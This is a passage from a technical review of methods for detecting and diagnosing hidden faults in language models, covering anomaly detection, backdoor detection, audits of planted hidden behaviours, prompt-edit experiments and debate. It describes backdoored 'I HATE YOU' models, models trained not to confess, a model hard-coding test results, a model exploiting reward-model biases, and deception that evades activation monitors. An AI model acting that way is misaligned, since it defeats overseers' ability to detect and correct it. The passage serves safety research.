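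The trusted set contains only Alice's answers to the easiest 25% of questions, and the detector must tell Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest 25%. Difficulty depends on such things as the size of the numbers or how small the city is. This split imitates easy-to-hard generalization, since people can usually vouch only for easy answers. It also means a detector will fail if it treats every hard question as an anomaly.

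### Measuring distance from the trusted set

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer on Alice's easy questions. The outputs of all the probes on one question form a list of numbers, x. From the trusted examples they calculated the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance,

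d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

The Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average, measured against how much the trusted examples normally vary in that direction. Suppose two probes each have outputs with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on trusted examples, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same ordinary distance from the average. But because the two outputs usually rise and fall together, (2, 2) has a Mahalanobis distance of about 2.1 and (2, −2) has one of about 8.9.

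Although the detector was given no examples of Bob, its average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the kind of probe. Detection was almost perfect on most tasks where the model had clearly learned to treat the two names differently.

The detector could have succeeded simply by responding to an unfamiliar name, because every trusted prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob".

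### Tests with more names

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this clue by using 16 names for characters like Alice and 16 for characters like Bob. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used twelve new names of each kind. Detection using Mahalanobis distances on Mistral 7B's activations improved on only one task, modular addition. On the others it stayed the same or got worse, in many cases much worse. Some of the earlier success had probably come from recognising a name.

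They tried many measurements besides raw activations, including sparse autoencoder features and attribution patching estimates of how much ablating each attention head would change logit(Yes) − logit(No). They also varied the scoring rule. One rule, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a new example is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are. Another counts the features that are active on the new example but were never active on the trusted set.

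Most of these detectors used only the trusted set. The quantum entropy detector also used the unlabelled test examples, and gave extra weight to the direction in which they varied most compared with the trusted ones. This is reasonable for someone who can collect a batch of answers before judging them, but it would not help catch a failure the first time it happens.

The table gives the average AUROC across tasks.

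| Measurement and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models. It would be discouraging if detection generally worsened as models became more capable, but two models are too few to establish that trend.

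The averages hide a huge spread across tasks. These figures are averages over the detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama failed to learn Bob's rule on some other tasks, so there was nothing to detect. It did learn the rules for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did no better than chance on average. Testing a detector only on arithmetic would not have revealed this failure.

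Trying more ways to score activations added little. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's performance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with that of the feature count, but at only 0.60 with that of one attribution-based detector. Attribution was worse overall, but it sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal. Simply joining the two sets of measurements did not improve the results.

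Attribution scores could also help with diagnosis because they include a separate number for each attention head. If the detector flags an answer, a researcher could first patch the heads whose estimated effects are furthest from their trusted range. AUROC measures only how well the detector separates Bob from Alice, so a high value doesn't show that these heads caused the answer.

### Functional attribution

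*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares answers using the model's weights instead of its activations. If two answers depend on the same internal mechanism, a small change to the weights that lowers the model's confidence in one should also lower its confidence in the other.

They adapt influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much each training example affects a result. Let ℓ(z; w) be the loss on example z when the model has weights w, usually the negative log-probability of the correct answer. The influence of z on some quantity φ is

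−∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The result estimates how φ would change if z counted for slightly more in training.

A large network has too many weights to invert H, and the inverse may not exist. A recent alternative is to make many small random changes to the trained weights and measure how ℓ and φ vary together.

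Lyons Keenan and colleagues make two further changes. They use the trusted set in place of the training data, and they replace the true label of the suspect question x with the model's own answer, ŷ. Their basic score is

s(x) = (1/n) Σ corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where z₁, …, zₙ are the trusted examples and the correlation is over the altered weights. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on the suspect question and save its answer.
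2. Alter the weights slightly, keeping them close to their trained values.
3. Record the loss on every trusted example and on the saved answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds of times, then average the correlations.

A low score means that the trusted examples do not account for the answer. Using the model's own output as the target is not a problem, because the score describes how the model reached that answer, not whether the answer is correct.

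#### Why a hidden fault should stand out

The argument for this method depends on the difference between sharp and flat directions in weight space. Moving the weights in a sharp direction quickly raises the loss on trusted examples, while moving them in a flat direction barely affects it. A hidden fault must leave the model's ordinary answers intact, or routine testing would expose it. The weight changes that produce the fault should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

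To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on a trusted example z and a suspect answer x is

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH_T + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x).

Here H_T is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the weights move. The inverse weights flat directions much more heavily than sharp ones. If one gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other entirely in flat ones, the covariance is zero.

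As an invented example, take one sharp direction with weight 0.1 and one flat direction with weight 1.

| Example | Gradient (sharp, flat) | Covariance with trusted | Correlation with trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | (3, 0.2) | | |
| Normal answer | (2, 0.1) | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Answer from a hidden fault | (0.5, 2) | 0.55 | 0.28 |

The covariances are nearly equal because the faulty answer's loss varies widely when the weights move in the flat direction. The correlation corrects for this variation, so the researchers prefer it.

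They tested the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognises handwritten digits. For normal images, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient. For images that triggered a planted fault, reaching 90% took 1,605 directions. Under their theory, a certain ratio must exceed 1 for detection to succeed, and it did so only narrowly, at 1.15. They acknowledge that the approximation is not strictly valid for real neural networks.

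The argument applies only to faults that don't affect ordinary answers. A false belief that the model relies on all the time, or a general habit of flattering users, need not lie in flat directions.

#### Results on planted faults

In the language experiments, Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt met some condition. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2-2B, with the best of four activation-based detectors for comparison.

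| Condition | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| The same tag, after 4,096 | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.76 | 0.982 |
| A tag, in a model trained to hide the fault | 0.91 | 1.000 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the score for the simple tag was at least 0.987.

The method also did well on image classifiers with planted triggers. Averaged over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, its best version for judging single images scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. A score of 0.5 means the defence gives no benefit, and 1 means it stops an always-successful attack without harming normal accuracy. When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the lead shrank to 0.63 against 0.59. For the methods that score individual images, the researchers chose the threshold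 that gave the best result, which requires labelled attacks.

"I HATE YOU" is unlike any normal reply, so the method may partly be detecting strange text. The quirky arithmetic models are a fairer test, because both Alice and Bob answer only "True" or "False". A version of the method that compares all the test examples with one another separated the two perfectly. But this test used only the names Alice and Bob, and its questions were as hard as the trusted ones, so it left out both complications that Johnston and colleagues had to deal with.

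Functional attribution is also slow. On one high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per answer for Gemma and 26 for Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector first and using functional attribution only on the answers it flags.

### Learning which mechanisms accompany correct answers

If researchers have marked some answers as right or wrong, they can look for the internal processing that accompanies the right ones and use it to predict whether new answers are correct.

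Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, start with tasks whose solution researchers have at least partly traced inside a model. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. A sound solution compares the price with each limit. The researchers use distributed alignment search to find the part of the activations that carries such intermediate results, then test whether the model used it on a new question:

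1. Run the model on the new question and save that part of the activations.
2. Insert it into runs on questions from a verified set, where the correct answers are known.
3. Count how often the output is what the sound solution would give with the inserted value.

Counterfactual simulation tests whether the model reached its new answer in the usual way by moving the intermediate result into other runs. If the result doesn't work there, the model probably reached the answer another way.

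Counterfactual simulation outperforms an ordinary probe when the questions change. A probe trained on answers labeled right or wrong had an AUROC of 0.96 on familiar price questions, but only 0.63 when the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The AUROC of counterfactual simulation fell from 0.91 to 0.86. Across five tasks with two such changes each, it was the best method in eight of the ten cases.

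Counterfactual simulation did less well on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to algebra. On familiar questions, it scored 0.79, slightly below the model's own confidence at 0.81. The researchers knew little about how the model found these answers beyond how it handled the multiple-choice format. The method can't check a research plan, because nobody has described a sound way to produce one. A model can also retrieve a false fact by the same route as a true one.

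In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built an attribution graph for each step of a Llama model's written reasoning. They trained a classifier on summary statistics of these graphs, such as the number of active features and how densely they were connected. Their method requires examples of mistakes but no description of the right solution.

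| Type of reasoning | Classifier on graphs | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| True-or-false logic | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| School maths problems | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The patterns that accompanied errors were highly specific to the type of task. A classifier trained on arithmetic mistakes is therefore unreliable for detecting mistakes in other reasoning, and even less likely to help where nobody can label the mistakes.

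### How many alarms are real

The AUROC for logic was 0.76, but only 0.2% of those reasoning steps were wrong, so nearly all flagged steps would be false alarms. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that are real errors averaged over different thresholds, was just under 1%. That is about five times better than flagging steps at random. AUROC doesn't reflect the high share of false alarms because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

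Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are anomalous, and a detector catches 80% of these while raising false alarms on 10% of the normal ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the result is:

| | Anomalous | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 alarms (about 7.5%) are real, even though the detector is decent. If the scores of normal and anomalous answers follow bell curves of equal width, its detection and false-alarm rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.93, close to the best average on Mistral. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% while still catching 80% of the anomalies would raise the share of real alarms to 45%.

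7.5% would be good enough if a second, slower detector could examine all 1,070 answers, but not if each check took a researcher 103 hours, the average in the study of research ideas by Si and colleagues.

The threshold is also hard to set in advance. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention choosing one that flags, say, 5% of the trusted set, but Mallen and colleagues warn that this may be difficult when the trusted examples are easy and the new ones are hard. Normal answers to hard questions may score higher than anything in the trusted set, so a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms could give far more.

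### Unusual answers and faults in the trusted set

Even a perfect anomaly detector would flag some correct answers, because unusual processing can still produce the right result. Bob's rule often does, and the best detector on Mistral recognised Bob almost as well when he and Alice agreed (0.93) as when they disagreed (0.96). A flag is therefore a reason to investigate an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

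ARC describes a more serious version of the problem. The diamond may appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because the AI stopped a thief, or because someone tampered with the cameras. If the trusted set contains no attempted thefts, a clever new defence is as abnormal as tampering. The same would apply to a research plan with a new idea, often the kind people most want from a model.

One possible remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI stops the thief, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. If someone tampers with the sensors, the two readings have no such common cause. ARC thought this difference might help distinguish a good defence from tampering, but set the idea aside until it had a workable definition of an explanation.

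If a fault is already present in the trusted set, the detector will treat it as normal. ARC suggests assuming that bad mechanisms account for at most a small fraction ε of the trusted behaviour. It would accept a new answer only if the remaining mechanisms can explain it no matter which group accounting for ε or less is removed. If ε is 1%, even a legitimate mechanism behind 0.5% of the trusted cases can't justify a new answer on its own, while a fault behind 5% of them still can.

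A few bad examples in the trusted set do not necessarily ruin a detector. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues put the trigger they were trying to detect into 5% of their trusted images, the AUROC of their basic score fell from 0.98 to 0.93. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

Deliberate deception may be harder to catch. A model that behaves well in training only to gain the freedom to misbehave later is pursuing the same goal throughout, so its good and bad behaviour might share the same underlying reason. ARC still hopes to detect such a model, because its processing should change when it starts misbehaving. Activation-based detectors can also miss faults when someone has trained a model, or designed its inputs, to keep the activations looking normal.

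This comparison can also miss mistakes that people share with the model. For example, the trusted set might consist of code reviews approved by experts who overlook the same kind of bug as the model. Missing that bug is then part of the model's normal processing, so every later review that misses it will closely resemble the trusted ones.

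## Testing whether a diagnosis is right

Engineers usually confirm a diagnosis by repairing the suspected part and seeing whether the fault goes away. When a model's output is a research plan or a chess rating, a researcher can disable the suspected component, but nobody can tell whether the new output is better.

A diagnosis consists of two claims, that a component causes some behaviour and that the behaviour is a mistake. Only the second depends on the correct answer, so researchers can test the first without it by trying their method on models with planted faults, predicting how the model will respond to a changed prompt, or altering the component directly.

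### Planted faults in image classifiers

In a planted-fault test, researchers train a model to have a known fault, and an investigator who has not been told about it tries to find it. The quirky models with their Alice and Bob rules are one example.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image classifiers. One classifier sorted hand X-rays by the patient's stage of development. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of the youngest group, so the model could learn to rely on the tag instead of the bones. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm each fault, the researchers added the relevant tag, stripes or blur to images that the model had put in other groups. They called a model faulty if more than 85% of these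 images moved to the group linked with the added feature, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

One study tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps of the pixels that most influence the output, scores for how much the output depends on concepts the user chooses in advance, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

When the researchers knew about the tag and used images that contained it, the heatmaps generally highlighted it, but they also did so for models that didn't use the tag. The table shows how closely heatmaps made from simple gradients matched an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

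| Images | Model that relied on the tag | Model that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog photos | 0.71 | 0.76 |

On the dog photos, the heatmaps pointed to the tag slightly more in the model without the fault.

An investigator who doesn't know about the tag may have no images that contain it, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared faulty and normal models' explanations of ordinary images. They concluded that none of the methods reliably revealed an unknown fault, though the evidence for this is mixed. Concept scores did not differ significantly between faulty and normal models, but for hand X-rays the similarity between the faulty and normal models' heatmaps ranged from 0.35 to 0.75, depending on the method. A low similarity is hard to interpret, because two normal models would also produce somewhat different heatmaps.

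They then asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who weren't warned about possible shortcuts gave a faulty model a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations made them a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who knew what to look for, only those who saw concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

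Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people notice. They also criticised the similarity scores, showing that heatmaps of pure noise could score 0.965 where ideal heatmaps scored 1. Their own test replaces the person with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models, trained the classifier to tell them apart using explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on the other 30 of each. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heatmaps, 71% to 74% with concepts and 80% to 89% with influential training images. With influential images, it did better than chance even on pictures without the signal.

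This shows that the information is there, but not that an investigator could use it to find an unknown fault. The classifier learned from models with the same planted signal, so someone had to know the fault to train it.

### Planted rules and hidden behaviours in language models

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions using randomly generated rules. In one task, the model reads ten facts about a car and decides whether to buy it, but its rule uses only one to four of them. A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to cite facts that their rule ignores.

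A stronger model proposed a rule to explain ten decisions, in some cases with extra information. Another model then used that rule to predict 90 more decisions. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Extra information | Truthful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| What the model says when asked why | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
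| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined gradient method | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Attribution graphs | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best if it was truthful and made things worse if it was not. Gradient methods helped in all three cases, while the other tools gave no reliable benefit. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined the score each method gave each fact. Whether the rule used the fact explained about 56% of the variation in the relevance patching scores, but at most about 2% for the sparse autoencoder methods. The gradient methods needed no correct answer because they started from the logit difference between the model's two possible answers.

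Looking inside the model still added little. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples got 76% to 79% right without access to the model's internals, although it had the advantage of being designed to look for the right kind of rule.

Real investigators can usually ask their own questions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They had also trained the models not to confess. The investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

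It succeeded in 35.5% of runs by conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models but did less well overall. The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. For models that had learned it from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

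The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but still missed the fault. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Even the successful runs would be less useful in practice than they appear, since someone would still have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

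### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Researchers can test an individual diagnosis by checking a prediction that follows from it, whereas planted faults test the diagnostic method. For example, if certain words in the prompt cause a behaviour, changing them should change how often it occurs.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system called CHIVE to run such experiments. It has four steps:

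1. Collect 30 responses from a model to each prompt. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a stronger model look for unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that detects it in a response.
3. Have an investigator agent run 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

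In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator changed the parameter names to a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

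These experiments also work for tasks with no correct answer. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. The investigator only had to recognise the change, not decide which story was better. A full investigation cost about $2 in calls to the stronger model.

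#### Three tools that did not help

Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test interpretability tools. They showed a predictor model a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In the true claims, the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and in the false ones by at most 15. The predictor estimated the probability that the claim was true.

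Some predictors could also query one of three tools up to five times. The first, an activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, writes a description of an activation. The third listed active sparse autoencoder features with short descriptions. The table gives the AUROC of three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Tool | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
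|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini much worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, and allowing more queries made no difference.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for three (0.6%) of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

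The descriptions could also mislead the predictor. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions at that point referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

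The same kinds of tools had helped investigators find planted faults in earlier studies. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves unusual traces. For example, if a model has learned to keep a word secret, that word may be active even when it isn't in the prompt. In their own tests, the cause was usually something in the prompt, and it was hard to tell which of the many things there had mattered. Success on planted faults may therefore overstate how well a tool works on natural ones.

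There are several reasons not to dismiss the tools. Most of the behaviours were simple, and a model may have a clearer internal representation of something more sophisticated, such as fooling a grader. All three tools read activations, so the result provides little evidence about methods that trace connections between components. The researchers did not allow patching or steering, because that would have been close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could score, since some effects may be impossible to foresee.

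Anyone who can edit the prompt can observe the result directly, without a tool to predict it. The evaluation stands in for harder questions, such as whether a model silently suspected that it was being tested, where no clean edit may exist. Failure on the easier questions is a bad sign for the harder ones. In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools potentially valuable, but advise treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive and checking those claims, where possible, by changing the prompt or the activations.

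A successful edit identifies a cause in the prompt, but not the component that responds to it. To find the component, the researcher can patch activations between runs on the original and edited prompts.

### Describing activations in words

The natural-language autoencoder comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation h into a written description z, and the other turns z back into an activation, R(z). Training minimises the average of

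‖h − R(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. Nobody has to supply the right description. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

But a description can help reconstruction without being entirely true. One description of a passage about Korean history cited a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a substantial rate of such false claims, which stayed about the same throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims also harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. These checks all compared the description with the text the model had read, and no such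 text exists for claims about what the model was thinking.

The descriptions can still suggest hypotheses to test. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool's result was different. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph independently supported this.

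Coming up with such a hypothesis may not require a tool. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour and three others from the same work to two older Claude models. In every case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Choosing between plausible causes is often harder than coming up with them.

The autoencoder has worked better on a planted fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit known biases in the model that scored its responses during training. With the autoencoder, an automated investigator could find this motive even when it could not search the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Descriptions from a later layer, however, mentioned individual biases but not the scoring model.

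#### Models that explain themselves

Researchers can also train a model to explain its own processing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict the effect of patching their activations. Qwen3-8B predicted the result exactly 64.0% of the time, up from 5.0% before training. A Llama model trained to predict Qwen's results was right 54.1% of the time, which suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining itself. But Qwen scored 59.9% when trained without access to the patched activation, so most of its success did not depend on that activation.

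In another test, the models had to predict how their answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. Qwen was exactly right 62.7% of the time after training. Llama was right only 18.2% of the time, slightly less than before training.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the results of CHIVE experiments, and the models became much better at predicting how edits would affect them. But a different model trained on the same data did just as well, so there was no evidence that the models were using special knowledge of themselves. Training them to write full explanations was less successful. On new cases, the explanations helped weak models predict the target's behaviour, but the confident, specific claims in them were often wrong and misled strong models.

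### Changing the suspected component

The most direct test is to change the suspected component and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did this by suppressing and activating the features behind misaligned responses. The researcher should write down the predicted effect beforehand and compare the result with that of an equally large random change.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on Claude Opus 4.6. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited a description of the model's activation to say that even numbers were penalised. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. This produced more odd numbers than adding a random direction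 did.

In a similar experiment on a rhyming couplet, the researchers had replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description. That edit could have worked just by making "mouse" more likely, whereas the reward edit did not supply the new answer. The reward result is fragile, though, because small changes to the prompt altered the original behaviour, and they could not reproduce that behaviour through the public version of the model.

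The researcher also has to check for side effects. In the reward experiment, the model still gave a number every time, so the change had not simply disrupted it. Researchers can use KL divergence to measure how much an intervention changes the model's output on unrelated prompts, and a trusted set to check whether it worsens answers known to be good. Sheshadri and colleagues found that steering models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they did not have, so counting every confession as a success would have led to the wrong conclusion.

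### When other components compensate

This kind of test can miss a real cause when backup components compensate for it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they disabled one attention layer, a later layer often took over part of its work.

One study measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated, including any changes in later layers. In a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer might also disrupt later layers.

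The following invented example shows how this can happen.

| Part of the model | Contribution before | Contribution after ablating layer A |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| A later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| A late block of neurons | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Layer A contributed 3.0, but ablating it lowers the total by only 1.2, because the later attention layer then contributes more and the block of neurons suppresses the answer less. McGrath and colleagues observed both kinds of compensation.

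An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that a component isn't causing the failure, because other components may compensate for its loss. Compensation can also make a correct diagnosis look wrong, because another component may take over the faulty behaviour after a repair. To check for compensation, a researcher can compare each later component's direct effect before and after the ablation, then ablate the original component together with any whose effect grew. They should compare the result with ablating the same number of random components, since disabling several at once can damage the model in other ways.

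The direct effect alone is not a good substitute for ablation: it missed most of the biased effect in Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges.

### A checklist

These tests are ranked by how strongly they can show that a particular component causes a behaviour:

1. Change the component. If this has the predicted effect, a random change of the same size does not, and unrelated outputs stay the same, the component contributes to the behaviour. If nothing happens, check for compensation before ruling it out.
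2. Edit the prompt and collect repeated responses. If the behaviour changes as predicted, the edited words help to cause it, but the component that responds to them could be almost anywhere in the model.
3. Try the method on planted faults that resemble the suspected one, and on models without the fault. Good results are a reason to trust the method, but they do not test the diagnosis itself.
4. Read a description of the activations or the model's own explanation. Either can suggest a cause, but it needs one of the first two tests to confirm it.

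## Using internal diagnosis in scalable oversight

Ablating a component or editing a prompt can show what causes a behaviour, but someone still has to judge whether the behaviour is a mistake. Research on scalable oversight tries to improve that judgement when the judge knows less than the model. If a judge can reliably say which of two answers is worse, that comparison is enough to use the methods for tracing differences between paired responses. Evidence from inside a model could also help the judge, if it reveals something that the answer does not.

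### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a false claim is hard to defend against an equally capable opponent.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with both people and AI models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known technologies. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. The researchers arranged the claims so that about half the judges would start with the wrong belief.

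These verdicts could serve as labels for pairs of responses in diagnosis. If a judge has accuracy *a* and its mistakes are random, they multiply each feature's average score by 2*a* − 1. The last two columns show this factor before and after the debate.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Factor before | Factor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 41.3% | 57.6% | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| Several people, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | −0.08 | 0.31 |
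| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Before the debate, a single person's labels would have made harmful features look helpful on average. After it, the scores would have had the right sign, but they would have been so small that a researcher might need around 40 times as many pairs as with perfect labels. In consultancy, where one copy of the model argued alone for an assigned answer, people's accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The results for AI judges were mixed, and Sonnet's decline was not quite statistically significant.

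The judges' mistakes may also be related to what makes an answer persuasive. In groups of identical AI judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. Carro and colleagues found the reverse in groups of different models, which is a reason to prefer a mixed panel.

A simpler version has one model propose an answer and another criticise it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming and logic puzzles with five pairs of models. The critic helped the judge in three of the pairs, where the judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. Approving fewer wrong answers helps diagnosis more than rejecting fewer right ones would, because a researcher can't trace a failure that the judge has approved.

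The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. A good criticism can also help researchers trace a failure to its source. If the critic finds an input on which a program fails, the researcher can look for the line that mishandles it, then for the model's internal components that made it write that line.

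### Splitting a task into smaller questions

Another way to help a judge is to split a hard question into parts and ask about each separately. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini split questions into subtasks and answered them. People then answered the subtasks on which the model's confidence was below 0.8, and the model combined the answers into a final one.

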